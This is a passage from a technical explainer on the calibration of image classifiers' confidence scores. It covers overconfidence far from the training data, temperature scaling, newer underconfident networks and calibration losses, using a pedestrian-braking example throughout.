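Even with that guarantee, the emergency brake would need another rule. Its threshold for the pedestrian score was 0.1, and an even split over three classes gives 0.33, so the car would brake for every sufficiently strange object. An even split reflects the classifier's uncertainty better than a score of 0.9999 does, but braking for a false detection can also kill people.

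### What happens inside the range of real images

The proof requires α to grow without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying the pixel values in a photograph of a pedestrian by 1.2 gives a brighter photograph, and a confident classification of it may well be right.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on how networks generalise beyond their training data, warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU networks. The results do not apply to some newer designs. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales a layer's outputs for each input separately, which keeps the logits bounded however large the input is. The confidence then cannot tend to 1, but bounded logits can still be large enough to give a score of 0.9999.

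The limit matters more when an input has no natural upper bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to models that predict disease progression from brain scans and elapsed time, and reports that the limiting behaviour appears at practical time horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed data. For photographs, only experiments can show whether the theorem describes a real danger.

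Hein and colleagues trained a residual network, a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 test set, its average confidence was 0.949 and its accuracy was 91%. They then showed it images that belong to none of its ten classes, so every answer was wrong. Its average confidence was 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. Both averages are lower than on the familiar images, but not nearly low enough to serve as a good warning.

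The last test used adversarial noise. A search routine started from a noise picture and adjusted each pixel by up to 0.3 to maximize the network's confidence. The average confidence reached 1.000, although the adjusted pictures still looked like noise and were well inside the permitted range. Because they came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a camera would produce such a picture.

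Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's construction, which multiplies an input by a factor α, on images of uniform random noise. For each image, they found the smallest α that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median α was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. They then clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range. Across four networks trained on different data sets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received confidence above 95%.

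This shows that the effect can persist when pixel values are bounded, though the clipped images are unusual. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which gives a mostly white image with scattered darker specks. A road camera will rarely produce such an image, except perhaps when it malfunctions.

### Training on noise

No correction to the finished scores can help, so Hein and colleagues changed the training. In the simpler version, CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and an extra term in the loss penalises the highest class score on each one. This term is smallest when all classes score the same. In the stronger version, ACET, a search routine first adjusts each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence as much as it can, and the penalty applies to the adjusted image.

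| Test pictures | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET hardly changed the test error (8.4%, compared with 8.9% for standard training), so its main drawback is the extra computing time. Its result on noise is almost perfect, since 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence with ten classes. ACET's search was necessary because training on plain noise, as CEDA does, lowers confidence on those noise images but not on images close to them. CEDA's confidence on adversarial noise was still 0.985.

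Results on real photographs are very uneven. Confidence fell by two thirds on house numbers but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs of other objects. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar pictures have a structure similar to the training pictures. This case is the important one for the brake, because a picture of a mattress on a road would have the same camera, asphalt and daylight as the training pictures, so it is probably more like the CIFAR-100 test than like noise.

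The theorem still applies to the retrained networks. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, 3.4% of the scaled noise images still had confidence above 95% on the CIFAR-10 network, as did 50.2% on the network trained on house numbers.

### Averaging over the last layer's weights

Training produces one setting of the weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over settings and averages their scores. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, doing this for only the last layer is enough to limit confidence far from the training data.

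With two classes, one logit m decides the answer. If the last layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, m has a standard deviation s that depends on the picture, and the averaged score is approximately the ordinary two-class score of

m / √(1 + πs²/8).

Far from the data, m still grows in proportion to α. But s does too, because the features multiply the uncertainty in the weights as well as the weights themselves. The ratio of m to s therefore levels off, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

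How far the limit falls below 1 depends on the spread of the weights. If s is half of m, the limit is 0.96, and if s is twice m, it is 0.69. The theorem therefore rules out certainty in the limit, but not high confidence. Engineers can lower the limit by assuming a wider spread, but this also lowers confidence on familiar pictures. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the spread by balancing high confidence on familiar pictures against low confidence on uniform noise.

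They used a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and derives its spread from the curvature of the loss. It needs no retraining and, with two classes, leaves every decision unchanged. For a network that distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence fell from 0.989 to 0.506 on noise scaled by a factor of 100, and from 0.963 to 0.764 on the network's own test images. For a network that distinguished two handwritten digits, average confidence on familiar images fell from 0.999 to 0.794. Hein and colleagues' digit network misclassified only 0.5% of its test images, and if this one was anywhere near as accurate, 0.794 is severe underconfidence.

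There is no proof for more than two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested that case experimentally, with noise scaled by 2,000. They report that all the Bayesian methods did well, but their figures include a clear exception. Applying the Bayesian treatment to only the last layer lowered confidence on this noise to 0.174 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 0.999 for handwritten digits. An approximation covering all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered it to 0.556 on the digits.

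The method changed the confidence scores of real unfamiliar pictures more than it changed their ranking against familiar ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.625 to 0.459. Researchers usually measure the ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

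The starting figure of 0.625 is lower than the 0.800 that Hein and colleagues' network, another residual network trained on CIFAR-10, averaged on house numbers. The theorem applies equally to both networks, so training details that it ignores must account for much of how they behave on real pictures.

### An extra class that grows faster

An ordinary "other" class fails far from the training data because its logit grows no faster than the rest. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compute the extra class's logit from the squares of the features and allow only positive weights on them. If the features grow in proportion to α, the other logits do too, but the extra class's logit grows as α² and eventually exceeds them. They proved that no original class's score can then tend to 1,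 whatever the rest of the network looks like, and that for ReLU networks the extra class has the highest score in the limit for almost any input.

The proof doesn't cover the distances before that limit. Suppose the extra logit in the earlier example is 0.01α² − 5. At α = 20 it is −1, and the pedestrian score is still 0.950. At α = 50 the extra logit is 20 and the pedestrian logit is 25, which gives a pedestrian score of 0.993. The extra logit exceeds the pedestrian logit only from about α = 58. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous pictures labelled as "other", so that its logit is high for unfamiliar pictures closer to the training data.

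Their comparison of methods is the best evidence on how much high confidence far from the training data matters for real pictures. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures, then measured the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. The results are averages of five runs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Noise scaled by 10,000 | Six other image sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
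| Standard softmax confidence | 100% | 51.1% |
| Even scores trained on the miscellaneous pictures | 100% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian clusters fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The results in the two columns are largely unrelated. Training for even scores does very well on the other image sets and fails completely on scaled noise, while the Gaussian clusters catch all the scaled noise but let through 38% of the rest. Squaring the features solves the problem of distant inputs, but it gives no advantage over the ordinary extra class on the other image sets (two of which are noise within the valid range), where the improvement comes from the 300,000 auxiliary pictures. So a proof about distant inputs is little evidence of how a classifier will handle a mattress, and a method that catches mattresses may do so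 because its auxiliary pictures included similar objects.

### Why confidence often falls anyway

Softmax confidence is moderately good at telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. It would be useless for this if ReLU networks were confident about everything unfamiliar. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why it works as well as it does. They cite AUROCs of 75% to 99% across data sets and network designs, and note that methods built for this task typically add only 1 to 5 points.

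Part of the explanation is the arrangement of the last layer's weights, which form one vector per class. Pearce and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the regularised training loss is lowest when these vectors have equal lengths and point as far from each other as possible, which for three classes means angles of 120 degrees. Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement, which leaves large regions between the classes where confidence is low. When they fixed the vectors in worse arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three handwritten digits, accuracy stayed around 99.5%, but confidence became much less useful for detecting photographs of clothing.

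The other part is that a deep network works as a filter. Its late features respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, such as the loop of a 9. An unfamiliar picture usually lacks these patterns or has them in odd combinations, so the feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class. A shorter vector acts exactly like a higher temperature. In the simplified formula that Pearce and colleagues propose, the confidence is

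1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r (1/(K − 1) + c))),

where r is the length of the feature vector and c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class vector. With three classes, r = 4 and c = 1, this gives 0.995. Halving the length lowers it to 0.909.

The filter idea was tested by training a network on digits shrunk to nine-by-nine grids of black or white pixels, then feeding it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained something resembling a digit.

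This also explains why the theorem is a poor guide to photographs. In a diagram with two inputs, the obvious way to get far from the data is to magnify a training example, which lengthens its feature vector and raises the confidence. An unfamiliar photograph is far from the data in a different sense, because its pixel values are ordinary but it lacks the patterns the network responds to.

Pearce and colleagues then examined why confidence fails. They trained a residual network on each of five small-image data sets and used the other four as unfamiliar pictures. A score based on all the softmax values reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. An estimate of how densely the training pictures fill the feature space around the input reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to ambiguity among the familiar pictures and to softmax extrapolation, in which feature vectors outside the training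 clusters still get high confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, short of a perfect score, to feature overlap, in which an unfamiliar picture produces nearly the same features as a familiar one.

The averages combine data sets with different main causes. Extrapolation was the larger cause for the two greyscale data sets, accounting for 3.2 points against 0.5 for overlap on digits, and 9.7 against 1.5 on clothing. Overlap was larger for the three sets of colour photographs, and on CIFAR-100 it accounted for 17.5 points against 2.0 for extrapolation. The division between the two causes depends on the density estimate, since anything the estimate misses counts as overlap. Still, the main problem for colour photographs seems to be overlap, which the theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't describe.

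Overlap is also harder to repair, because the features have to change. If a mattress and a pedestrian produce the same features, no choice of temperature, distribution over the last layer's weights or density estimate on those features can separate them. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had been pretrained on a large, varied image collection. These networks had almost no overlap, and their softmax scores alone gave an average AUROC of 99.5%. The tests were easy, though, because they treated images as different as satellite photos, pets and bean leaves as unfamiliar to one another.

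Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to unfamiliar pictures from unrelated data sets, and say that confidence may work less well on other kinds. They also make no claim about calibration. A score can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless for flagging unfamiliar pictures. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 85% on house numbers, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

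## Experiments on familiar images, and what recalibration repairs

The theorems on training explain why scores tend to be too high, but not how much too high they are in a real network. Researchers measure this on test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, which is the easiest case a classifier will face. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from 1998, with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The residual network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%. This surprised them because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had reported in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems.

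The contrast was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the ECE was 4.6% for the residual network and 3.0% for LeNet. An accurate network has less room for overconfidence. If it is right 95% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points. On house numbers, a 152-layer residual network had an ECE of 0.44%, but it also misclassified only 1.98% of the pictures. Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of ECE to error rate was similar on other data sets. So a low ECE on easy pictures is weak evidence that the same design will be calibrated on hard ones.

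### Depth, width, normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied four properties separately to find out what had changed since LeNet. On CIFAR-100, they first made a residual network deeper while keeping 64 filters in each layer, then kept the depth at 14 layers and added filters. The ECE grew substantially in both cases, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

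The third property was batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer using their average and spread over the current batch of training pictures. It speeds up training and made very deep networks practical. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, whatever the learning rate.

The fourth was weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. In the 110-layer network, increasing weight decay lowered the ECE, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the account of margin growth. It also means that an engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will probably set it too low for the best calibration.

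One training run shows the conflict between low error and accurate confidence scores. The network was a 110-layer residual network with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. At epoch 250, a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowered both the test error and the test loss. The loss then climbed for the rest of the run while the error fell from 29% to 27%. The version with the fewest errors also had some of the most inflated confidence scores.

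Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, only that miscalibration is closely related to greater capacity and weaker regularisation. They are right to be cautious about the general claim. Each of their four experiments changed one property of a network and held the rest fixed, which is good evidence about that network. But LeNet and a modern residual network differ in many ways at once, and the experiments don't show how much each difference contributed, or that the next generation of networks would follow the same trend.

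### Temperature scaling

The repair that Guo and colleagues recommend is very simple. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The score of class k becomes

exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, a higher one makes them more even, and a lower one makes them more extreme. Dividing the logits 5, 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2.5, 1 and 0. The pedestrian score falls from 0.947 to 0.766, while the animal score rises from 0.047 to 0.171 and the cone score from 0.006 to 0.063.

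Dividing the logits by a positive number leaves them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The car's behaviour can still change, because braking depends on the pedestrian score, not the predicted class. Suppose the logits are 5 for cone, 2 for pedestrian and 0 for animal. The predicted class is "cone" at either temperature, but the pedestrian score rises from 0.047 to 0.171, which crosses the threshold of 0.1 and makes the car brake.

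To choose T, engineers set aside labelled pictures that the network was not trained on. They freeze the network, compute its logits for these pictures and search for the temperature that minimises average cross-entropy, the same loss used in training. The training pictures would not work, because nothing stops margin growth on pictures that the network always classifies correctly.

In the two-class example from the theory of training, the network had a margin of 4, but the best margin for new pictures was about 2.2. The fitted temperature is therefore 4/2.2, or 1.8, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.90 and the loss from 0.418 to 0.325. In this simple case, temperature scaling exactly undoes the inflation. If longer training had pushed the margin to 6, the temperature would have been 2.7 and the final scores would have been identical.

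A single temperature worked very well in the experiments, although it could not be expected to work as neatly on real networks, whose margins differ from picture to picture. Guo and colleagues compared it with more flexible corrections of the same kind. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant, and matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant.

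| Network and pictures | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% |

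A ResNet is a residual network, and the number in its name is its number of layers. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After temperature scaling, the 110-layer ResNet was better calibrated on CIFAR-100 than LeNet, even when LeNet was also temperature scaled.

Matrix scaling failed because it has too many parameters to fit. With 100 classes it has 10,100, but CIFAR-100 had only 5,000 held-out images. It overfitted those images, which repeated the original problem. Vector scaling could use a different multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly the same.

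Guo and colleagues also tried methods that sort scores into bins and replace each score with the frequency observed in its bin. Temperature scaling came first in 10 of the 15 combinations of network and picture set, and was at most 0.6 points behind the best method in the other five. Their conclusion that it beats every alternative on pictures therefore slightly overstates their results. The binning methods can also change the predicted class. Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit.

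### What one number can repair

Temperature scaling became standard long before anyone examined its mathematics closely. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) collect and prove several of its elementary properties, some of which matter to an engineer who has to defend the method.

A search for the best temperature T cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, because the held-out loss is a convex function of 1/T. If the network misclassifies at least one held-out picture, exactly one temperature minimizes the loss.

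If the classifier gets every held-out picture right, there is no best temperature, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the scores go to 0 and 1. This is a realistic danger with small calibration sets. A classifier that errs on 2% of pictures has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 held-out pictures, and the fit would then push it towards complete certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either adding a little smoothing to the fit or forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the procedure never adds confidence. However, a network that starts out underconfident needs a temperature below 1.

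At the best temperature, the average loss implied by the scores equals the average loss on the held-out pictures. In the two-class example, a confidence of 0.98 implies an average loss of 0.09, because a network whose scores of 0.98 were accurate would rarely be wrong. The actual loss was 0.42 before scaling. At T = 1.8, both losses are 0.325. The fit matches only this average over the whole calibration set, so the implied and actual losses can still differ at particular levels of confidence, for particular classes or in particular kinds of weather.

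Mattei and Loureiro also show that raising the temperature makes the scores for any one picture more even under practically every reasonable measure of spread. This result does not extend to averages across pictures. The average pedestrian score over a whole day's driving can move unexpectedly when the temperature changes, so whether it matches the actual share of pedestrians needs a separate check.

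A company that buys its classifier from a supplier and receives only the scores can still apply temperature scaling. Nobody can recover the logits from the scores, but raising each score to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, the square roots of 0.9465, 0.0471 and 0.0064 are 0.973, 0.217 and 0.080, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063, as before.

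In a result they present as new, Mattei and Loureiro prove that among corrections that are linear in the logits, such as matrix scaling, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the predicted class. This helps explain why temperature scaling is hard to beat, but it also means that any more flexible correction with the same guarantee has to be nonlinear.

Suppose a two-class network again has a margin of 4 on each of 100 pictures and is right on 90. It answers "cone" 90 times, with 3 errors, and "pedestrian" 10 times, with 7 errors. Temperature scaling sets the confidence to 0.90 on every picture, and the ECE is zero. Yet only 3 of the 10 "pedestrian" answers are right, so a car that brakes when the pedestrian score is 0.90 would brake for seven cones. On the "cone" answers, the pedestrian score is 0.10, although only 1 picture in 30 shows a pedestrian.

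Vector scaling could correct both scores, but it would have to lower the pedestrian score on those ten pictures to 0.30, which would change the predicted class to "cone". That might be unwelcome in a product that reports only the winning class, but it would not affect the brake, because 0.30 is still above the threshold. Keeping the predicted class is therefore a much weaker reason to prefer temperature scaling when the system acts on the score of one particular class.

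Guo and colleagues found nearly equal multipliers for all classes, which suggests that their networks had little error of this kind. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are each divided evenly among their classes, so results on them can't show whether one temperature is enough for data in which pedestrians are rare.

### Newer networks with better calibration

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues at Google repeated the comparison with more recent networks. They released measurements for 180 models from 16 families, and their main analysis covers seven families, all tested on ImageNet. Three of these matter most here. BiT is a family of residual networks. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and processes them with a design that came from language models. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses only fully connected layers. ViT and MLP-Mixer have no ordinary convolutional stack.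 All three families were first trained on very large labelled collections and then on ImageNet.

All three were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, so higher accuracy does not always mean worse calibration. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, was also well calibrated for its accuracy. But models that learned first from pictures without labels (SimCLR) or from noisy social-media hashtags (ResNeXt-WSL) had larger calibration errors than ordinary residual networks of similar accuracy.

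Since one temperature can remove average over- or underconfidence, Minderer and colleagues also compared the networks after temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested on the other 40,000. Scaling made the differences between families clearer. At a given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR. BiT's remaining calibration error, roughly 1.9% for the smallest BiT model, was about the same as that of the 2017 residual networks after scaling. So networks with better-calibrated raw scores do not always have less error after scaling.

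Size had a smaller effect than the 2017 experiments suggested. Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE but made fewer mistakes, and BiT did not match the vision transformers' combination of accuracy and calibration at any size. The amount of data used in the first stage of training had no consistent effect. For one BiT network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% with 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. Training larger BiT networks for longer made them more accurate but less well calibrated, much as in the 2017 run.

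Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that the architecture is responsible, particularly the assumptions built into it about how images are laid out. They call this speculation, and the evidence doesn't establish it. The model families also differ in their training routines, and no experiment trained a convolutional and a non-convolutional network in exactly the same way.

They also tested the networks on ImageNet photographs altered with blur, pixelation and similar damage at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, but calibration declined more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. The effect of size reversed under heavy damage, where the larger members of most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. On newly collected photographs, drawings and deliberately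 difficult pictures, the families that did best on ImageNet mostly did best again. This is encouraging, but a pattern across families doesn't guarantee how well a single network will do in new conditions.

Minderer and colleagues examined whether a user should prefer a more accurate network or a better calibrated one. They assumed a fixed penalty for ignoring the network's answer and a larger penalty for accepting a wrong one. They compared a large BiT network with a small one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower but whose error rate was 8 points higher. The large network led to a lower penalty as long as the user ignored no more than 70% of the answers, and the other families gave the same result.

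This is a sensible warning against choosing a network by its ECE. It applies poorly to the emergency brake, because the harm from ignoring an answer isn't fixed. Ignoring one does no harm on an empty road but may kill a pedestrian in front of the car. The paper adds that real consequences are complex and may give a different result.

### Newer networks that are underconfident

The next generation of networks erred in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three current networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three established ones (a residual network, a vision transformer and the Swin Transformer). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, while BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

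On ImageNet, all three newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the pictures and had an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 77%. The vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%. Among the newer networks, higher accuracy went with worse raw calibration, as it did in 2017, but this time the scores were too low.

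ConvNeXt also shows that convolutions don't determine the direction of the error. The convolutional networks of 2017 were overconfident, and this one is underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in safety-critical work, where cautious predictions are often preferable. This holds if low confidence leads to a harmless second look, but not for automatic braking, because an underconfident network gives too much of the total to the lower-scoring classes, and one of these may be "pedestrian". Suppose it gives a picture of a cone the scores 0.85 for cone, 0.12 for pedestrian and 0.03 for animal, and the car brakes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. The pedestrian score then falls to 0.02 and the car drives on. If 0.02 is the right figure, the uncorrected network made the car stop dangerously for a cone.

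Temperature scaling works in this direction as well. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and the vision transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%. After scaling, ConvNeXt, the more accurate of the two, was also the better calibrated. Two methods that are more flexible, one fitting a rising step function to the scores and the other a smooth curve, did even better on ImageNet. Temperature scaling barely changed the Swin Transformer's ECE, so presumably most of its calibration error can't be corrected by adjusting a single number.

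#### Damaged and newly collected pictures

In the distribution-shift tests, increasing damage to the ImageNet pictures made the established networks less calibrated, as expected, but lowered the ECE of the newer networks even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the original procedure, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the ECE of the established ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

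Much of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so as the shift grows, an underconfident network's confidence first matches its accuracy and then exceeds it. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, an underconfident family of networks, and warned that such networks are better calibrated only at a particular amount of shift, not in general.

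Cancellation is only part of the explanation, however. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the established ones, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely damaged images. After recalibration, the newer networks also kept a lower ECE than the established ones under severe shift.

Recalibrating on clean pictures can remove the accidental protection that underconfidence gives a network when pictures are damaged. A temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence on clean pictures by sharpening the scores, but this makes calibration worse once damage has made the network overconfident. At the two highest levels of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. For ConvNeXt, it improved calibration on the fresh photographs but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because an older network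 got them wrong. The residual network and the vision transformer, which tend to be overconfident, improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

#### Medical pictures

For anyone working with images other than web photos, the study's most useful test covers four medical collections: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The collections range from 780 images to more than 109,000. Hekler and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer and retrained them on each collection.

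The ranking of the model families changed, and the two convolutional networks, one old and one new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to convolutions picking out local patterns at several scales, which suits standardised medical images, but they didn't test that explanation. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections here, ahead of the flexible methods that had worked best on ImageNet. The corrections worked well on the skin images and less well on the other three collections.

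On skin pictures with artificial damage, calibration worsened as errors increased for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Retraining had removed the unusual behaviour seen on damaged ImageNet pictures. The researchers conclude that this behaviour came from the training, especially the huge number of similar pictures in it, and not from the layers. This is probably the most important finding for a car maker, because a network's good record on ImageNet belongs to one set of weights, and retraining the network on road pictures changes those weights.

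The study's ImageNet comparison uses only one trained version of each of six designs, and Hekler and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of architecture, data, augmentation and regularisation. Six networks are enough to refute the rule that modern networks are overconfident, but too few to show that they are generally underconfident.

### Changing the loss instead

Label smoothing aims instead to prevent the error during training. It takes a little of the target probability away from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With three classes and a share of 0.1, the targets become 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The loss on a picture is then lowest at a finite margin between the logits of log 28, or about 3.3, and a larger margin raises it. The method's weakness is that it gives a clear picture of a pedestrian the same target as a blurred one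 taken at dusk.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score of the labelled class and γ is a number the engineer chooses. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.0025 at p = 0.95. Pictures that the network already classifies confidently then hardly affect the weights, so their margins grow much more slowly. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) note in *Calibration in One Go* that both methods can be seen as ordinary cross-entropy plus a reward for more even scores.

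Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not minimised by the true probabilities. If a certain kind of smudge is a pedestrian in 70% of cases, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.70, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.58. With unlimited data, focal loss would therefore produce an underconfident network. In practice, the method relies on this downward bias to offset the upward bias from overfitting, but nothing ensures that the two are equal.

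Minderer and colleagues tested label smoothing by training EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of it. Before recalibration, some smoothing always seemed better than none, though the best amount depended on how badly the test images were damaged. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of damage. They conclude that smoothing only shifts the average confidence, as temperature scaling does, but without tuning it to the right value. They advise training without smoothing and setting the temperature afterwards.

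The loss functions proposed in 2026 are more elaborate. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) combine the focal factor with an extra class called "unknown" and a penalty that applies when a wrong class scores higher than "unknown". They compared their loss with others on CIFAR-100, averaging results over five runs.

| Loss | Accuracy, VGG-16 | ECE, VGG-16 | Accuracy, ResNet-110 | ECE, ResNet-110 |
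| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socrates | 71.3% | 3.5% | 77.4% | 2.9% |
| Focal | 71.9% | 7.5% | 76.6% | 6.5% |
| Brier (squared error) | 53.9% | 6.5% | 74.3% | 4.3% |
| CCL-SC (two-phase training) | 72.4% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 10.4% |

VGG-16 is an older convolutional network with 16 layers. Socrates loss has a good balance here, but its inventors ran these tests, and it did not do best in all of them. On images of house numbers, its ECE was 2.5%, while a rival method reached 0.6% with the same accuracy.

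CCL-SC had the lowest ECE on house numbers, 0.57%, but got only 19.6% of the pictures right. Its accuracy was identical in all five runs, which suggests that the network had learned to give every picture the same answer with a confidence of about 0.2. Its confidence would then match its accuracy, making it almost perfectly calibrated but useless as a classifier.

The experiments also show that changing the loss alone can make an overconfident network underconfident. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer residual network was underconfident with focal loss, although the same design with ordinary cross-entropy was the standard example of overconfidence in 2017. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found that temperature scaling did not improve networks trained with their loss, and they argued that it can correct only overconfidence. The ConvNeXt result contradicts that explanation. It is more likely that these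 networks are overconfident for some classes or scores and underconfident for others, which no single temperature can fix. Their finding that vector scaling helped in most cases supports this explanation.

Kalampalikis and colleagues keep the ordinary loss but give the last layer, which they treat as the part that sets the confidence, a lower learning rate than the rest of the network. On three datasets of small images, a 101-layer residual network trained this way generally matched or beat separate recalibration on the loss for new images, and it needed no calibration set. This would be useful where labelled images are scarce. However, the method still fits everything to the training images, so a held-out test is as necessary as before.

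Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, list three general drawbacks of earlier methods of this kind: they require retraining, which is expensive and awkward for a network already in use; they often lower accuracy; and other researchers have reported cases in which they failed to improve calibration. Huang and colleagues were promoting their own recalibration method, but the results for label smoothing and the table above support at least part of their criticism.

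A published calibration figure cannot replace a measurement on the network in question, even when the design has the same name. Minderer and colleagues report ECEs of 1.0% and 1.7% for two vision transformers on ImageNet, and Hekler and colleagues report 3.8% for another. Differences in training data and in the number of bins may both contribute to the gap. The size and direction of the error depend on the architecture and the whole training recipe, including the weight decay and the loss. A car maker who retrains the pedestrian classifier for longer, adds label smoothing or moves to a newer design has to measure the calibration again and fit a new temperature, which may be above 1 where the old one was below it, or the reverse.

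## Experiments on changed images: weather, blur, new sources and attack

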